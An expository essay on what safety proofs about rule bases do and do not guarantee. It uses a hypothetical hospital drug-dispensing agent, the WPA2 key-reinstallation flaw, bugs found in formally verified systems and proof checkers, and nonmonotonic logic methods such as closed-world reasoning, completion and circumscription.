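# Proofs about rule bases when new exceptions are found after deployment

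## What does a proof about a rule base establish?

A rule base is a finite set of formal rules from which a computer system derives what it may or must do. Hospitals use rule bases to check drug orders, banks to approve payments, and developers of AI agents to limit what an agent can do. Nearly every rule has exceptions, conditions under which its usual conclusion does not hold, and the people who maintain the rules list the exceptions they know about. Because the rules and the list are both formal, mathematicians and engineers can prove theorems about them. The most important theorems here are safety properties, which state that something harmful never happens.

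After a rule base is deployed, exceptions turn up that nobody had listed, and the system does harm that somebody had proved it would not do. The proof is usually still valid. It shows that a conclusion follows from its premises, and in these cases one of the premises was a false claim about the world. A small example shows exactly where the failure occurs.

### A hospital agent and its proof

Imagine a hospital in which a software agent controls the drug cabinet. Let x stand for one dose of a drug meant for one patient. Five statements about x matter:

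- Prescribed(x): a doctor has prescribed the dose.
- Allergic(x): the patient is allergic to the drug.
- Blocked(x): the exception list blocks the dose.
- Released(x): the agent releases the dose.
- Harms(x): the dose harms the patient, or would do so if the patient took it.

The hospital's proof has three premises.

- **R, the release rule.** For every x, Released(x) if and only if Prescribed(x) and not Blocked(x).
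- **E1, the exception list, version 1.** For every x, Blocked(x) if and only if Allergic(x).
- **H1, the hazard claim.** For every x, if Prescribed(x) and Harms(x), then Allergic(x).

The words "if and only if" in R mean that a dose cannot leave the cabinet any other way, such as with a spare key or an override button. In E1 they mean that an allergy always blocks a dose and that nothing else does. The hospital can make R and E1 true by building the agent properly. But H1 is the claim that a prescribed dose harms only allergic patients, and no programmer can make that true because it depends on drugs and bodies.

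The safety property, S, is that no released dose harms the patient: for every x, if Released(x), then not Harms(x).

A proof, or derivation, has a plain definition. The computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, describes it as a sequence of sentences, each of which is a premise, an axiom, or a consequence of earlier sentences by a rule of inference. The hospital's proof goes like this:

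1. Take any dose d and suppose Released(d).
2. By R, Prescribed(d) and not Blocked(d).
3. By E1, an allergy would have blocked the dose. So not Allergic(d).
4. Suppose that Harms(d). Step 2 supplies Prescribed(d), so H1 yields Allergic(d), which contradicts step 3. So not Harms(d).
5. Nothing in these steps depends on which dose d was. So S holds for every dose.

The hospital now has a proof that *if* R, E1 and H1 all hold, then S holds. S does not follow from any two of these premises. Without H1, for example, the agent could follow its rules exactly and still poison somebody.

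The proof also doesn't use the half of R that guarantees that a prescribed and unblocked dose is dispensed. An agent that kept the cabinet shut forever would still satisfy S.

### What a machine check adds

Anyone can check five steps by eye, but for a rule base with hundreds of rules, engineers write the proof in a formal language and have a program check every step. Lean is one such language. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem's statement means. Lean can determine whether the proof is valid, but not whether the statement is the one its users intended.

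The manual's strictest procedure is meant for proofs that may come from a malicious source, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. It builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, runs it through several independently written checkers, and confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms and that its statement matches one a trusted party wrote beforehand. The manual lists human error in that trusted statement among the things the procedure cannot exclude.

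The hospital's engineers can write H1 into the theorem, which then reads "if the hazard claim holds, no released dose harms". Or they can declare H1 as an axiom, a sentence that Lean accepts without proof. The theorem then reads "no released dose harms", and the same blue check marks appear beside it in the editor. Only a separate command, which prints the axioms behind a theorem, shows H1. According to the Lean Language Reference, a theorem that uses a custom axiom is valid only relative to the soundness of that axiom. A hospital director who sees only the check marks cannot tell that the guarantee depends on a claim about pharmacology.

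### The case of Ann

Ann has a prescription and no allergy. She also takes a second drug, the two drugs interact, and the dose harms her.

If a is Ann's dose, the facts are Prescribed(a), not Allergic(a) and Harms(a). Since Ann has no allergy, E1 gives not Blocked(a), and R then gives Released(a). The agent did what its rules required. Ann's dose was prescribed and did harm, so H1 implies that she is allergic. She is not, so H1 is false. S is also false, since a released dose has harmed a patient.

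The theorem still holds, and every step of its derivation is still valid. A counterexample to "if R, E1 and H1, then S" would need all three premises to be true and S to be false, but in Ann's case one premise is false.

The philosopher Richard Holton distinguishes counterexamples from exceptions in *The Exception Proves the Rule*. A simple statement about every member of a class can have counterexamples but not exceptions, and one counterexample refutes it. When we treat a case as an exception, we keep the rule and regard the case as special. H1, the hazard claim, is a statement about every dose, so Ann's case is a counterexample that refutes it. The hospital will presumably keep its practice of releasing prescribed drugs and add an exception for cases like hers.

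### Three questions that people run together

"Wasn't this proved safe?" is what everyone will ask after Ann's injury, and the question mixes up three others:

- Does the theorem have a proof?
- Does the system obey the rules?
- Do the premises describe the world?

For Ann's hospital the answers are yes, yes and no. A proof checker can check the theorem. Whether the agent obeys R and E1 depends on its code, the hardware and the ward, so answering that takes program verification, tests and logs. For example, a nurse who props the cabinet open violates R without touching the software. Although R and E1 are also premises, and are false if the agent disobeys them, it is more useful to reserve the question about the world for claims like H1, which stay false however well the system behaves. Evidence about such claims comes from pharmacologists and patients.

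*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) argues that a computer works from a model of its surroundings, and that every model leaves things out. A correctness proof relates the program to the model, and Smith wrote that no theory existed of how the model relates to the world. One of the paper's examples is a system that administers drugs. Its designers might model the absorption rate as proportional to the patient's weight or body surface area, or as a more complicated function of weight, age and sex. The program could be proved correct under any of these models, but which one is right depends on how the patient's body absorbs the drug.

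Smith's more famous example is a false alarm. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large contingent of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals back to earth. The officials who assessed the threat doubted the warning, partly because the Soviet leader Khrushchev was in New York. Nobody had proved the system correct, but Smith argues that a proof would not have helped, because the designers had not foreseen the moon's reflection.

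Four decades later, "no theory" sounds a little strong, because clinical trials and hazard analyses do test models against the world. But they supply evidence, which can be good or bad, and a proof checker cannot use evidence of that kind.

Exceptions that surface after deployment usually concern the match between the premises and the world, because a careful reader can find a gap in a proof or a bug in a program before deployment. Everything needed to find those errors is in the documents, whereas rereading R and E1 would not have revealed that Ann's two drugs interact. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson goes further in a magazine column quoted by the blogger egdaylight. She writes that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, and that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent with each other. Her "virtually all" is best read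 as an experienced engineer's judgement, but it supports the same conclusion.

### Why new facts leave the theorem standing

S still follows if the hospital adds the facts about Ann to its premises. McCarthy explains that each sentence in a proof needs only its own justification, from the premises or from earlier sentences, and adding premises does not remove that justification. A proof from a set of premises A is therefore also a proof from any set B that contains A. Logicians call this property monotonicity (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Non-monotonic Logic*, 2001).

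This is little comfort to Ann. The enlarged set of premises now contradicts itself, because it implies that her dose was harmless and also contains the fact that it harmed her. In classical logic, every sentence follows from contradictory premises, so the hospital has to withdraw something before it can reason sensibly again. Belief revision is the theory of how to choose what to withdraw.

Everyday reasoning is nonmonotonic, which means that added information can remove a conclusion. *Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński, 2007) gives the example of a Professor Jones who has an espresso in the campus café after lunch. At one o'clock, a colleague concludes that she is there and sets off to find her. Then the colleague sees people streaming out of the building and hears about a fire alarm. The colleague drops the conclusion without taking back any of the information that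 led to it.

Rules with exceptions tend to lead systems to reason this way. Raymond Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* explains why, using the rule that birds fly. One can write the exceptions into the rule, so that every bird flies if it is not a penguin, an ostrich, or another exception. But to conclude that a bird called Tweety flies, one must then prove that she is none of these. The rule is correct, but it can't be applied if all one knows is that Tweety is a bird. Reiter instead proposes a default, which lets one conclude that Tweety flies unless one can deduce from the available information that she is an exception.

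The hospital agent faces the same difficulty. Nobody records the hundreds of drugs a patient is *not* allergic to, so when the agent finds no allergy on record, it treats the patient as having none. This is an instance of the closed-world assumption, under which anything that cannot be derived from the recorded information counts as false. If Ben has a prescription and an empty allergy record, the agent concludes that it may release his dose. If a nurse then enters an allergy, the agent correctly drops that conclusion.

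So the hospital contains both sorts of reasoning. The agent's daily decisions are nonmonotonic, while the safety theorem is an ordinary monotonic result about the rules behind those decisions. Somebody who watches the agent change its mind about Ben might expect the theorem to adjust to Ann in the same way. It will not. (The example also takes for granted that the record lists every real allergy. If an entry is missing, the agent can obey its record and E1 can still be false of the patient.)

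The difference comes from the definition of a derivation. *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic*, by Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, sets out a logic in which some rules are defeasible, meaning that contrary evidence can defeat them. If facts and strict rules alone do not prove a conclusion, deriving it requires three things. An applicable rule must support it, the facts and strict rules must fail to establish the opposite, and every rule for the opposite must either fail to apply or lose to a stronger rule on the conclusion's side. Because these conditions range over the whole rule base, adding a rule can invalidate a derivation even if the rules it used are unchanged. McCarthy's definition of an ordinary proof has no such condition.

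### Restrictive and permissive exceptions

After Ann's injury the hospital will want to block interacting drugs. Write Interacts(x) for "the drug interacts with something else the patient takes". The new list is:

- **E2.** For every x, Blocked(x) if and only if Allergic(x) or Interacts(x).

This is a restrictive exception: it blocks an action that the rules used to allow. A permissive exception allows an action that they used to block. Suppose a patient's heart stops and there is no time to get a prescription. The hospital may decide that in cardiac arrest the agent can release a drug without one, while the exception list still applies:

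- **R2.** For every x, Released(x) if and only if (Prescribed(x) or Arrest(x)) and not Blocked(x).

The two changes affect different parts of the proof. Under E2, step 3 still works because an allergy still blocks a dose, but H1 remains false whatever the list contains. Changing the list protects the next patient like Ann, but to regain a guarantee the hospital must also replace H1 with a claim it can believe, for example that a prescribed dose harms only patients with an allergy or an interaction. Under R2, the derivation breaks. Released(d) no longer implies Prescribed(d), and H1 covers only prescribed doses, so step 4 no longer follows. The emergency dose may still be safe, but the hospital has no premise that covers it.

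Antoniou and colleagues handle the purely restrictive case with a formal device called a defeater. Their example is that a heavy animal might not be able to fly. The defeater blocks the conclusion that the animal flies, but it can't be used to conclude that the animal does *not* fly. An interaction warning could work the same way, as a reason to withhold the drug without concluding that it would do damage. A defeater is not enough for a permissive exception, which needs a rule with its own conclusion, "release the dose", and a ranking that puts this rule above the one that would keep the cabinet shut.

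S covers only the harm done by released doses, so "restrictive" does not mean "safe". For example, S is not violated if a patient in cardiac arrest dies because the agent waited for a prescription.

### Why nobody can list every exception in advance

A competent hospital would have included drug interactions on its list from the start. It is harder to say whether any hospital could write a list that never needs revising.

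The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that rules didn't need such a list. In a passage from *The Concept of Law* (1961) that Holton discusses, someone promises to visit a friend, but on the day finds that keeping the promise would mean neglecting a person who is dangerously ill. This is a good reason to break the promise, but it doesn't invalidate the rule about keeping promises. Hart wrote that the rule's exceptions are "incapable of exhaustive statement", but that "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule." Loui (1995), in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism*, finds perhaps the first clear statement of defeasibility in Hart's earlier paper on the ascription of responsibility and rights. Hart later disavowed that paper, but according to Loui, critics had always found the part on defeasibility the easiest to accept.

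AI researchers met the same difficulty when they tried to write common sense down as logic. McCarthy called it the qualification problem. A rule for crossing a river in a rowboat must require that the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken and of matching size. Adding more conditions makes the rule almost impossible to apply, yet anyone can still think of another. McCarthy imagines giving an inventive dunce the puzzle about missionaries and cannibals who must cross a river in a two-seat boat. The dunce proposes walking half a mile upstream and using a bridge, since the puzzle doesn't say there isn't one. If bridges are ruled out, the dunce suggests a helicopter, then a winged horse. When told the solution, the dunce objects that it could fail because the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it.

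McCarthy's proposal, circumscription, is a formal way to assume that the only obstacles to using the boat are those that can be deduced from what is already known. This is a fair convention in a puzzle, where the author decides what exists, but McCarthy notes that it is a conjecture when the river is real.

Holton points out that the case against complete lists is inductive. People have proposed many moral rules, and every one has turned out to have exceptions, but this does not prove that the next one must have them or that a complete list is impossible. The modest conclusion is that nobody should rely on finding rules without exceptions. That seems enough for a hospital, which keeps admitting new patients and buying new drugs.

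Holton also sees a problem with completing a sentence that ends in "unless". If it lists all the exceptions, it implies a completeness that Hart denied, but if it says only "unless there is a reason not to", it becomes trivial. Holton therefore adds a premise to each argument, which he calls "That's it", stating that there are no further relevant facts and principles that would overturn the conclusion. The premise does not list the possible exceptions, but it can be false, and Holton remarks that many real moral arguments go wrong because it is.

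H1 plays the same role in the hospital's proof. It names allergies as the exception, so the proof could use it, and one patient was enough to refute it. Ann's case would not have refuted "A prescribed dose is harmless unless something makes it harmful", but that statement would not have helped anyone decide whether to open the cabinet.

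## What has gone wrong in systems that had been proved correct?

In 2017, nearly every Wi-Fi device had a problem similar to the one in Ann's imaginary hospital. WPA2, the security protocol on most home and office networks, had a published proof of correctness. Two researchers then showed that an attacker within radio range could read traffic that WPA2 should have protected, even though what the proof had established about the session keys was still true.

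### Wi-Fi's four-way handshake

When a laptop joins a protected network, it already shares a secret with the access point (at home, usually the router), typically derived from the Wi-Fi password. The two devices then exchange four messages, called the four-way handshake. Each device contributes a fresh random number, and both compute the same session key from these numbers and the secret. Finally, each device installs the key, meaning it starts encrypting with it. The problem arose from the difference between having a key and installing it.

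*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proved the WPA2 handshake correct, with a separate proof for each part of the protocol. The results covered various configurations and ways of recovering from failures. They showed, among other things, that the session key stays secret and that each device is really talking to the other. The encryption used after the handshake had its own security proof.

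WPA2, the Wi-Fi encryption standard, relies on a counter that moves to a new value with every message. If a value repeats under the same key, an eavesdropper can use the repetition to decrypt messages. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using, which resets the counter and causes old values to repeat. The flaw was in the standard, so even code that followed it exactly was vulnerable. Vanhoef and Piessens wrote in *Release the Kraken* (2018) that some variant of the attack worked against every implementation.

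The attack did not reveal the session key or let anyone impersonate either device during the handshake, so the theorems about secrecy and authentication still held. Those theorems did not cover when or how often a device installs a key. This differs from Ann's case, where the safety property turned out to be false. Wi-Fi users had the property that was proved, but they also needed nobody else to be able to read their messages. That follows from the proved property only if a device never restarts the counter of a key in use, an assumption that neither proof covered.

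Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, found three simplifications in the 2005 model, each of which was enough to hide the attack. The model left out the properties of the encryption layer. It treated each part of the protocol as a single sequence of steps, without the repetitions that the standard permits. It also included only one counter, which belongs to the key for group messages, and assumed that this counter always increases, which is not true of devices that comply with the standard. This last simplification is a false claim about real devices, much as H1 was a false claim about patients, so not every statement in the 2005 analysis was true.

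### The patches and the second proof

The first repairs, which rested on informal arguments, failed. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures, and IEEE, which publishes the standard, adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 they bypassed both their own countermeasures and IEEE's, partly by using a power-saving feature. They concluded that preventing key reinstallation was harder than expected and called for a formal model of the standard.

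Cremers and colleagues built a model using Tamarin, a program that searches for proofs about protocols, assuming that the attacker controls the whole network. The model included the handshake, the distribution of group keys, the power-saving mode, the encryption, and how these interact. It also made the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the attacker learns the key if a device ever repeats a counter value. The real attack was less severe, but under this assumption, proving that a key stays secret requires proving that its counter never repeats, so "the session key stays secret" was a much stronger theorem in 2020 than in 2005.

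When the researchers left out the patches, the attacks appeared in the model, which is good evidence that it would have caught the original flaw. Two patches were enough to remove them:

- A device must not reset the counter of a key that is currently installed.
- A device must delete the group key before it enters the power-saving mode.

The first patch is in effect a restrictive exception, since a device now installs the key it receives unless it is already using that key. With both patches in place, Cremers and colleagues proved that the shared secret, the session key and the group keys stay secret, and that the handshake authenticates both sides. The analysis took around 70 lemmas, or intermediate theorems, and about two hours of computing. Nearly all of that time was spent on two lemmas stating that the devices never repeat a counter value.

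The new theorems have conditions too. The session key is safe only if the attacker has not obtained the shared secret, for example by watching somebody type the password. Cremers and colleagues neither proved that group-key reinstallation on the receiving device is impossible nor found a way to cause it. They also did not analyse individual products. Some Wi-Fi chips had a flaw called Kr00k, which made them continue transmitting after a device had disconnected. The researchers correctly point out that Kr00k does not invalidate their results, because those chips were not behaving as expected, but the results do not protect people who own such chips from the flaw.

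### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

The Wi-Fi proofs were about a design, but *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs about the code itself: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three are research prototypes in which several servers must keep their copies of the same data consistent.

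The team read the source code and documentation, listed each system's assumptions, and wrote tests for those that looked doubtful. They also ran the systems with a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets, cut disk writes short and produced spurious errors. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two.

A team spent more than eight months looking for bugs in systems that had been proved correct and found 16. Eleven were in the interface code, which connects the verified part of a system to the network, the disk and the users. Three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications, the formal statements of what the software should do. The team found none in the verified protocols, the complex procedures the servers use to coordinate.

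Two of the Chapar bugs arose because its algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers communicated over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. An old update that arrived twice could overwrite a newer one, so a user might see a reply but not the request it answered. Chapar's developers responded that the system is consistent if the network behaves as their model specifies. The hospital could say the same about its theorem and H1.

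IronFleet's specification left out a guarantee that its code provided. People who use such a system generally expect it to carry out each request exactly once, even if the request arrives twice, which matters especially if the request is a payment. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch this protection off, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers did not accept that this was a bug, because they had a different understanding of the property they had proved, but they added a comment to the code to clarify the property's scope.

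The worst tool bug was in IronFleet's build program. If the underlying prover crashed, the build program misread the output and reported that the software had passed, even if the software asserted something false.

Nine of the eleven interface bugs could make a server crash or hang. Some of those also corrupted data, but a server that only stops gives no wrong answers. Proving that servers keep responding was not a goal of Verdi or Chapar.

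### Wrong keys from a verified library

Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) describes a failure in libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library made by the company Cryspen. In November 2025 Filippo Valsorda reported that the library's digital-signature component produced different keys from the same starting value on two kinds of computer, when the keys should have been identical.

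The security advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025), traces the bug to substitute code that nobody had verified. To compute SHA-3, a standard function for producing digital fingerprints of data, libcrux uses an instruction built into some processors. On processors without that instruction, the library switched to the substitute code, which passed the wrong arguments. This produced wrong fingerprints, which made the signatures and shared secrets that depended on them wrong too. Cryspen fixed the bug in the next version.

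Karthikeyan Bhargavan of Cryspen took the blame for the faulty code. Bhargavan (2026) explains in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that this code never ran on the modern machines used for testing. As of February 2026, Bhargavan knew of no bugs in the verified code of libcrux. The older library HACL\*, which has 245,000 lines of verified source code, had needed its specifications corrected twice in nine years. Bugs in its unverified connecting code were more common.

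Nadim Kobeissi, of the rival firm Symbolic Software, is much harsher in *Verification Theatre* (2026), which describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and another Cryspen library. Nine were in unverified code, and one of them caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a wrong specification of multiplication that undermined the proofs built on it. The two accounts are easier to reconcile than their tone suggests, because Bhargavan was writing about verified code, while Kobeissi also counts errors in what the code was verified against, and revised the paper until June. A customer who sees the word "verified" would want to know about both kinds of error.

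### What failed in each case

The Chapar bugs are the clearest example of a false factual premise. Unlike the hospital's H1, this premise could be made true by programmers, for example by having servers acknowledge messages and resend lost ones. Most of the premises that failed in these systems were about things engineers build, so the cases are better evidence about software than about medicine.

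The WPA2 flaw was mainly a failure of specification, because the proved properties were narrower than the ones people relied on. Even correct implementations had the flaw. IronFleet's missing requirement is the same sort of failure. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), a study of security software written by AI coding agents, describes a case in which the specification was wrong. A routine in the encryption scheme FrodoKEM packed two bits of a message into each coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. All the proofs succeeded, and the error was found only when tests compared the output for the larger versions with known correct answers.

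In libcrux, as in most of the interface bugs, the model did not fully match the code. The proofs covered only part of the software that users ran. The same thing happened with lean-zip, a file-compression program that AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. Its main theorem states that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an AI agent ran more than 105 million tests and found no memory faults in the verified code. But it found a crash in the unverified part that reads archive files, and a memory error in the software that runs every Lean program.

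Sometimes the proof checker itself is faulty, and then there may be no valid proof at all. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, reports a flaw in the core of Lean that let it accept false statements, including 0 = 1. In July 2026 somebody used the flaw to publish a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. Lean reported that the proof used no axioms, and an independently written checker accepted it too, so running several checkers is a sensible precaution that can still fail. Lean's developers fixed the flaw within a day of the bug report. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) argues that verification tools should be treated as critical software and tested accordingly. One early effort of this kind led to fifty fixes in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs.

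### Why these cases give no failure rate

People write papers and blog posts about verified systems that fail, but usually not about those that run for ten years without trouble. Calculating a failure rate from these reports requires knowing how many systems there were and how hard people looked for bugs in each.

Fonseca and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they chose their systems before searching for bugs. But they warn against generalising from three systems and 16 bugs, and they cannot say how many bugs they missed. Their scope also affected where they found bugs. They excluded operating systems, hardware and the core of the verifiers, and all the serious tool bugs they found were outside that core, unlike the Lean flaw of 2026.

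They also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The verified prototypes had no protocol bugs, which is encouraging and consistent with the clean results for lean-zip's verified code. Still, the researchers decline to compare the totals. The unverified systems had far more features and users, and their bugs came from public reports, whereas the team searched the verified prototypes by hand. Verification seems to greatly reduce errors in the parts it covers, but by how much is unknown.

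## How does a proof rule out exceptions that nobody has listed?

Drug interactions appear nowhere in the hospital's five-step proof, but its conclusion covers every released dose, including Ann's. A conclusion that broad needs a premise that the listed cases are the *only* ones. The hospital wrote that "only" into R, E1 and H1 by hand. Most rule bases leave it out. A programmer writes "block the dose if the patient is allergic" and assumes that nothing else blocks it. In the late 1970s, computer scientists began to work out how to turn such unstated assumptions into premises.

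### Treating missing facts as false

A traveller who finds no direct Air Canada flight from Vancouver to New York in the timetable concludes that there isn't one. Reiter used this example to explain the closed-world assumption, which works as a rule of inference for databases:

- If the database does not imply P(c), conclude not P(c).

Here P is any property or relation, and c stands for whatever it applies to. The rule saves people from writing out many negative statements. Mott's *Default non-monotonic logic* gives the example of a teaching timetable with three entries, which contain seven names: three teachers, two subjects and two terms. Seven names can form 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 statements of the form "x teaches y during z". The timetable asserts three of these, and the closed-world assumption adds the negations of the other 340, including nonsensical ones such as "maths teaches maths during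 English".

Reiter warned that the closed-world assumption presumes perfect knowledge of the subject. If the people who keep the timetable don't know whether Air Canada flies from Vancouver to Chicago, they won't list the flight, and readers will conclude that it doesn't exist.

The assumption can also produce contradictions, though not if every rule is definite. A definite rule has the form "if p₁ and … and pₙ, then q", with no "not" among its conditions and a single statement as its conclusion. Reiter proved in 1978 that consistent databases of a slightly larger class, called Horn databases, stay consistent under the assumption. For definite rules, we can show this by counting a statement as true if the database implies it and false otherwise. A rule would then be false only if all its conditions were true and q was false. But if the database implies all the conditions, it also implies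 q. So every rule holds, and the added negations contradict nothing.

The closed-world assumption can produce a contradiction when the database contains an "or" statement. Suppose a patient starts two drugs on the same day and gets a rash. The nurse records that the patient is allergic to the first drug (p) or to the second (q). The database implies neither p nor q, so the closed-world assumption adds both "not p" and "not q", which together contradict the nurse's entry.

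The hospital's release rule contains an implicit "or" of the same kind. In classical logic, "the agent releases a prescribed dose if it doesn't block it" is equivalent to "the agent blocks or releases every prescribed dose". Ben, whose dose is b, has a prescription and an empty allergy record. The rules and his records imply neither Blocked(b) nor Released(b), so the assumption makes both false. That contradicts the release rule, so the database is inconsistent even though Ben is an ordinary patient. The hospital needs a method that determines which doses the agent blocks before determining which ones the agent releases.

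### From "if" to "if and only if"

PROLOG, a programming language based on logic, answers "no" when it can't find a proof. Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, described the rule behind this, which is to infer "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. Mott shows why this rule is invalid in ordinary logic. Suppose the only rules about p are "p if q" and "p if r". If q and r are both false, we can't derive either p or "not p" from these rules. To derive "not p", we would also need the sentence "if p, then q or r".

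Clark's completion adds that sentence. If the rules with the conclusion a are "a if b₁", …, "a if bₙ", the completion replaces them with:

- a if and only if b₁ or … or bₙ.

A statement counts as false if no rule has it as its conclusion. Clark showed that every negative conclusion reached by negation as failure follows from the completed database.

The hospital's programmers would write version 1 of the agent's rules like this:

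- Blocked(x) if Allergic(x).
- Released(x) if Prescribed(x) and not Blocked(x).

The completion of these two rules is exactly E1 and R. Ben's allergy record is empty, so Allergic(b) is false, which makes Blocked(b) false and Released(b) true.

The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* shows that the completion is always consistent and settles every question if the statements can be numbered so that each depends only on statements with lower numbers. In the hospital, Allergic and Prescribed can have the number 0, Blocked 1 and Released 2. Circular rules fail this condition. For example, to avoid giving a patient two interacting drugs, somebody might write "release the first unless you release the second" and "release the second unless you release the first". The completion then implies that the patient gets exactly one of them, but not which. Worse, if somebody forgets to mention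 time and writes "release any dose that you have not released", the completion is "Released if and only if not Released", which is a contradiction.

The completion has another advantage for a safety proof, which has to cover every dose. Under the closed-world assumption, Mott's timetable implies that neither Peter nor Paul nor Mary teaches maths in the first term, but not that nobody does, because there might be a teacher who isn't named in it. Reiter needed a further assumption, called domain closure, that everything has a name in the database. The completion doesn't need domain closure because it is a statement about every x. It does require that different names stand for different things, which hospitals can't assume. For example, a patient may have an allergy on file under her maiden name and an empty file under her married name.

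### Minimising the exceptions

McCarthy's circumscription takes another route. To circumscribe a predicate P in a statement A(P) is to assume that A(P) is true and that P applies to no more things than it has to. Brewka and colleagues write the result as:

- A(P) ∧ ¬∃p [A(p) ∧ p < P].

The second half means that no predicate p satisfies A while applying to only part of what P applies to. For version 1 of the exception list, P is Blocked, and A(Blocked) is the rule "for every x, if Allergic(x), then Blocked(x)". Suppose the agent also blocked a dose for a patient without an allergy. Then Allergic would be a smaller predicate that satisfies A, because replacing Blocked with Allergic gives "if Allergic(x), then Allergic(x)", which is always true. The formula forbids this, so the agent blocks a dose exactly when there is an allergy. This matches E1, as expected from a 1989 result by Gelfond and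 colleagues. They showed that circumscription and negation as failure are equivalent under some natural constraints, according to *Partially Finite Model Reasoning in Description Logics Extended Version* (2026).

Circumscription also handles statements of the form "p or q". McCarthy applied it to the statement that A is a block or B is a block, and concluded that either A is the only block or B is. The hospital would likewise conclude that exactly one of the two drugs caused the patient's rash. This conclusion is consistent, but nobody has checked whether the patient is allergic to both.

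McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, suggested writing rules with exceptions by means of a predicate for "abnormal", and then minimising that. Under this scheme, a bird flies unless it is abnormal in some relevant respect. The hospital could write down its beliefs about harm in the same way:

- If Prescribed(x) and not Abnormal(x), then not Harms(x).
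- If Allergic(x), then Abnormal(x).

Minimising Abnormal makes allergies the only abnormality, and H1 then follows from the first rule. The same technique can therefore produce both the exception list and the hazard claim, which ought to make the hospital suspicious.

Brewka and colleagues explain that one must let other predicates vary as well as minimise abnormality. If the hospital holds Harms fixed, any prescribed dose that does harm counts as abnormal, with or without an allergy, so H1 doesn't follow. To get H1, the hospital has to let Harms vary. In effect, the logician adjusts which doses do harm to keep the abnormal cases few.

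When we add the facts about Ann, her dose must be abnormal, because it was prescribed and did harm. Minimising now gives the claim that a prescribed dose does harm only if the patient is allergic *or the dose is Ann's*. There is no contradiction, and H1 no longer follows. But from this claim, R and E1, the hospital could prove that every released dose except Ann's is harmless. It would be strange to believe that just after discovering a dangerous interaction.

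### Where the safety proof uses closure

Closure is the step from "these cases" to "only these cases". The safety proof uses it in two places.

Step 2 infers Prescribed(d) and not Blocked(d) from Released(d). The programmers' release rule supports only the opposite inference, so this step uses the converse, which the completion added. Step 3 infers not Allergic(d) from not Blocked(d), using only the programmers' rule that an allergy blocks a dose. Step 4 applies H1, by which a prescribed dose does harm *only* if the patient is allergic. H1 is the line that excludes interactions and every other danger that nobody had thought of.

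No step uses the added half of E1, that *only* allergies block a dose. The hospital needs that half to prove that Ben will get his drug.

After Ann's injury, the programmers add the rule "Blocked(x) if Interacts(x)", and recalculating the completion turns E1 into E2. Step 3 now excludes interactions as well as allergies. Step 4 needs a wider hazard claim to match:

- **H2.** For every x, if Prescribed(x) and Harms(x), then Allergic(x) or Interacts(x).

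S follows again when H2 replaces H1. A computer can instantly calculate E2 from the new rules. It can also calculate H2 if somebody gives it the list of abnormal cases, but it can't determine whether a third danger exists.

### Complete by decision and complete in fact

The engineers built the agent to block only what is on the exception list, so the list is complete by definition. The hazard claim, however, is complete only if it leaves out no actual hazard.

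McCarthy's 1984 paper distinguishes several uses of nonmonotonic reasoning. One is to express a policy, for example that a meeting will take place on Wednesday unless somebody explicitly decides otherwise. Statistics about meetings can't refute a policy. Another is to set a convention for storing information, for example that a database marks only the birds that can't fly. McCarthy notes that if most of the birds in the database turned out to be flightless, the convention would be inefficient but not incorrect. A third use is to make a conjecture, which can be wrong, as when somebody guesses that an unfamiliar bird can fly.

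An airline's own timetable can be complete by stipulation, because the airline doesn't run flights that it hasn't scheduled. But leaving a medical form blank doesn't cure anybody's allergy. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, give a definition that makes the difference precise. Let K be the recorded database, and let Kⁱ be an ideal database that contains every true statement about the subject. For a query σ, such as "all of Ben's allergies", K is complete if

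- σ(K) = σ(Kⁱ).

The computer stores only K. In the survey's example, a small database about Marie Curie includes her Nobel Prize in Physics but not the one in Chemistry. On a closed-world reading, Curie never won the Chemistry prize, and checking the database alone would not reveal the error.

Razniewski and colleagues add that an ideal database makes sense only for questions with sharp answers, such as which countries are members of the United Nations. The question of what Albert Einstein's hobbies were has no sharp answer. He played the violin, but it's debatable whether going for walks and eating chocolate count. Harm looks more like hobbies than UN membership. Until the hospital decides whether a dose that makes a patient drowsy has harmed the patient, it isn't clear what H1 would have to be complete about.

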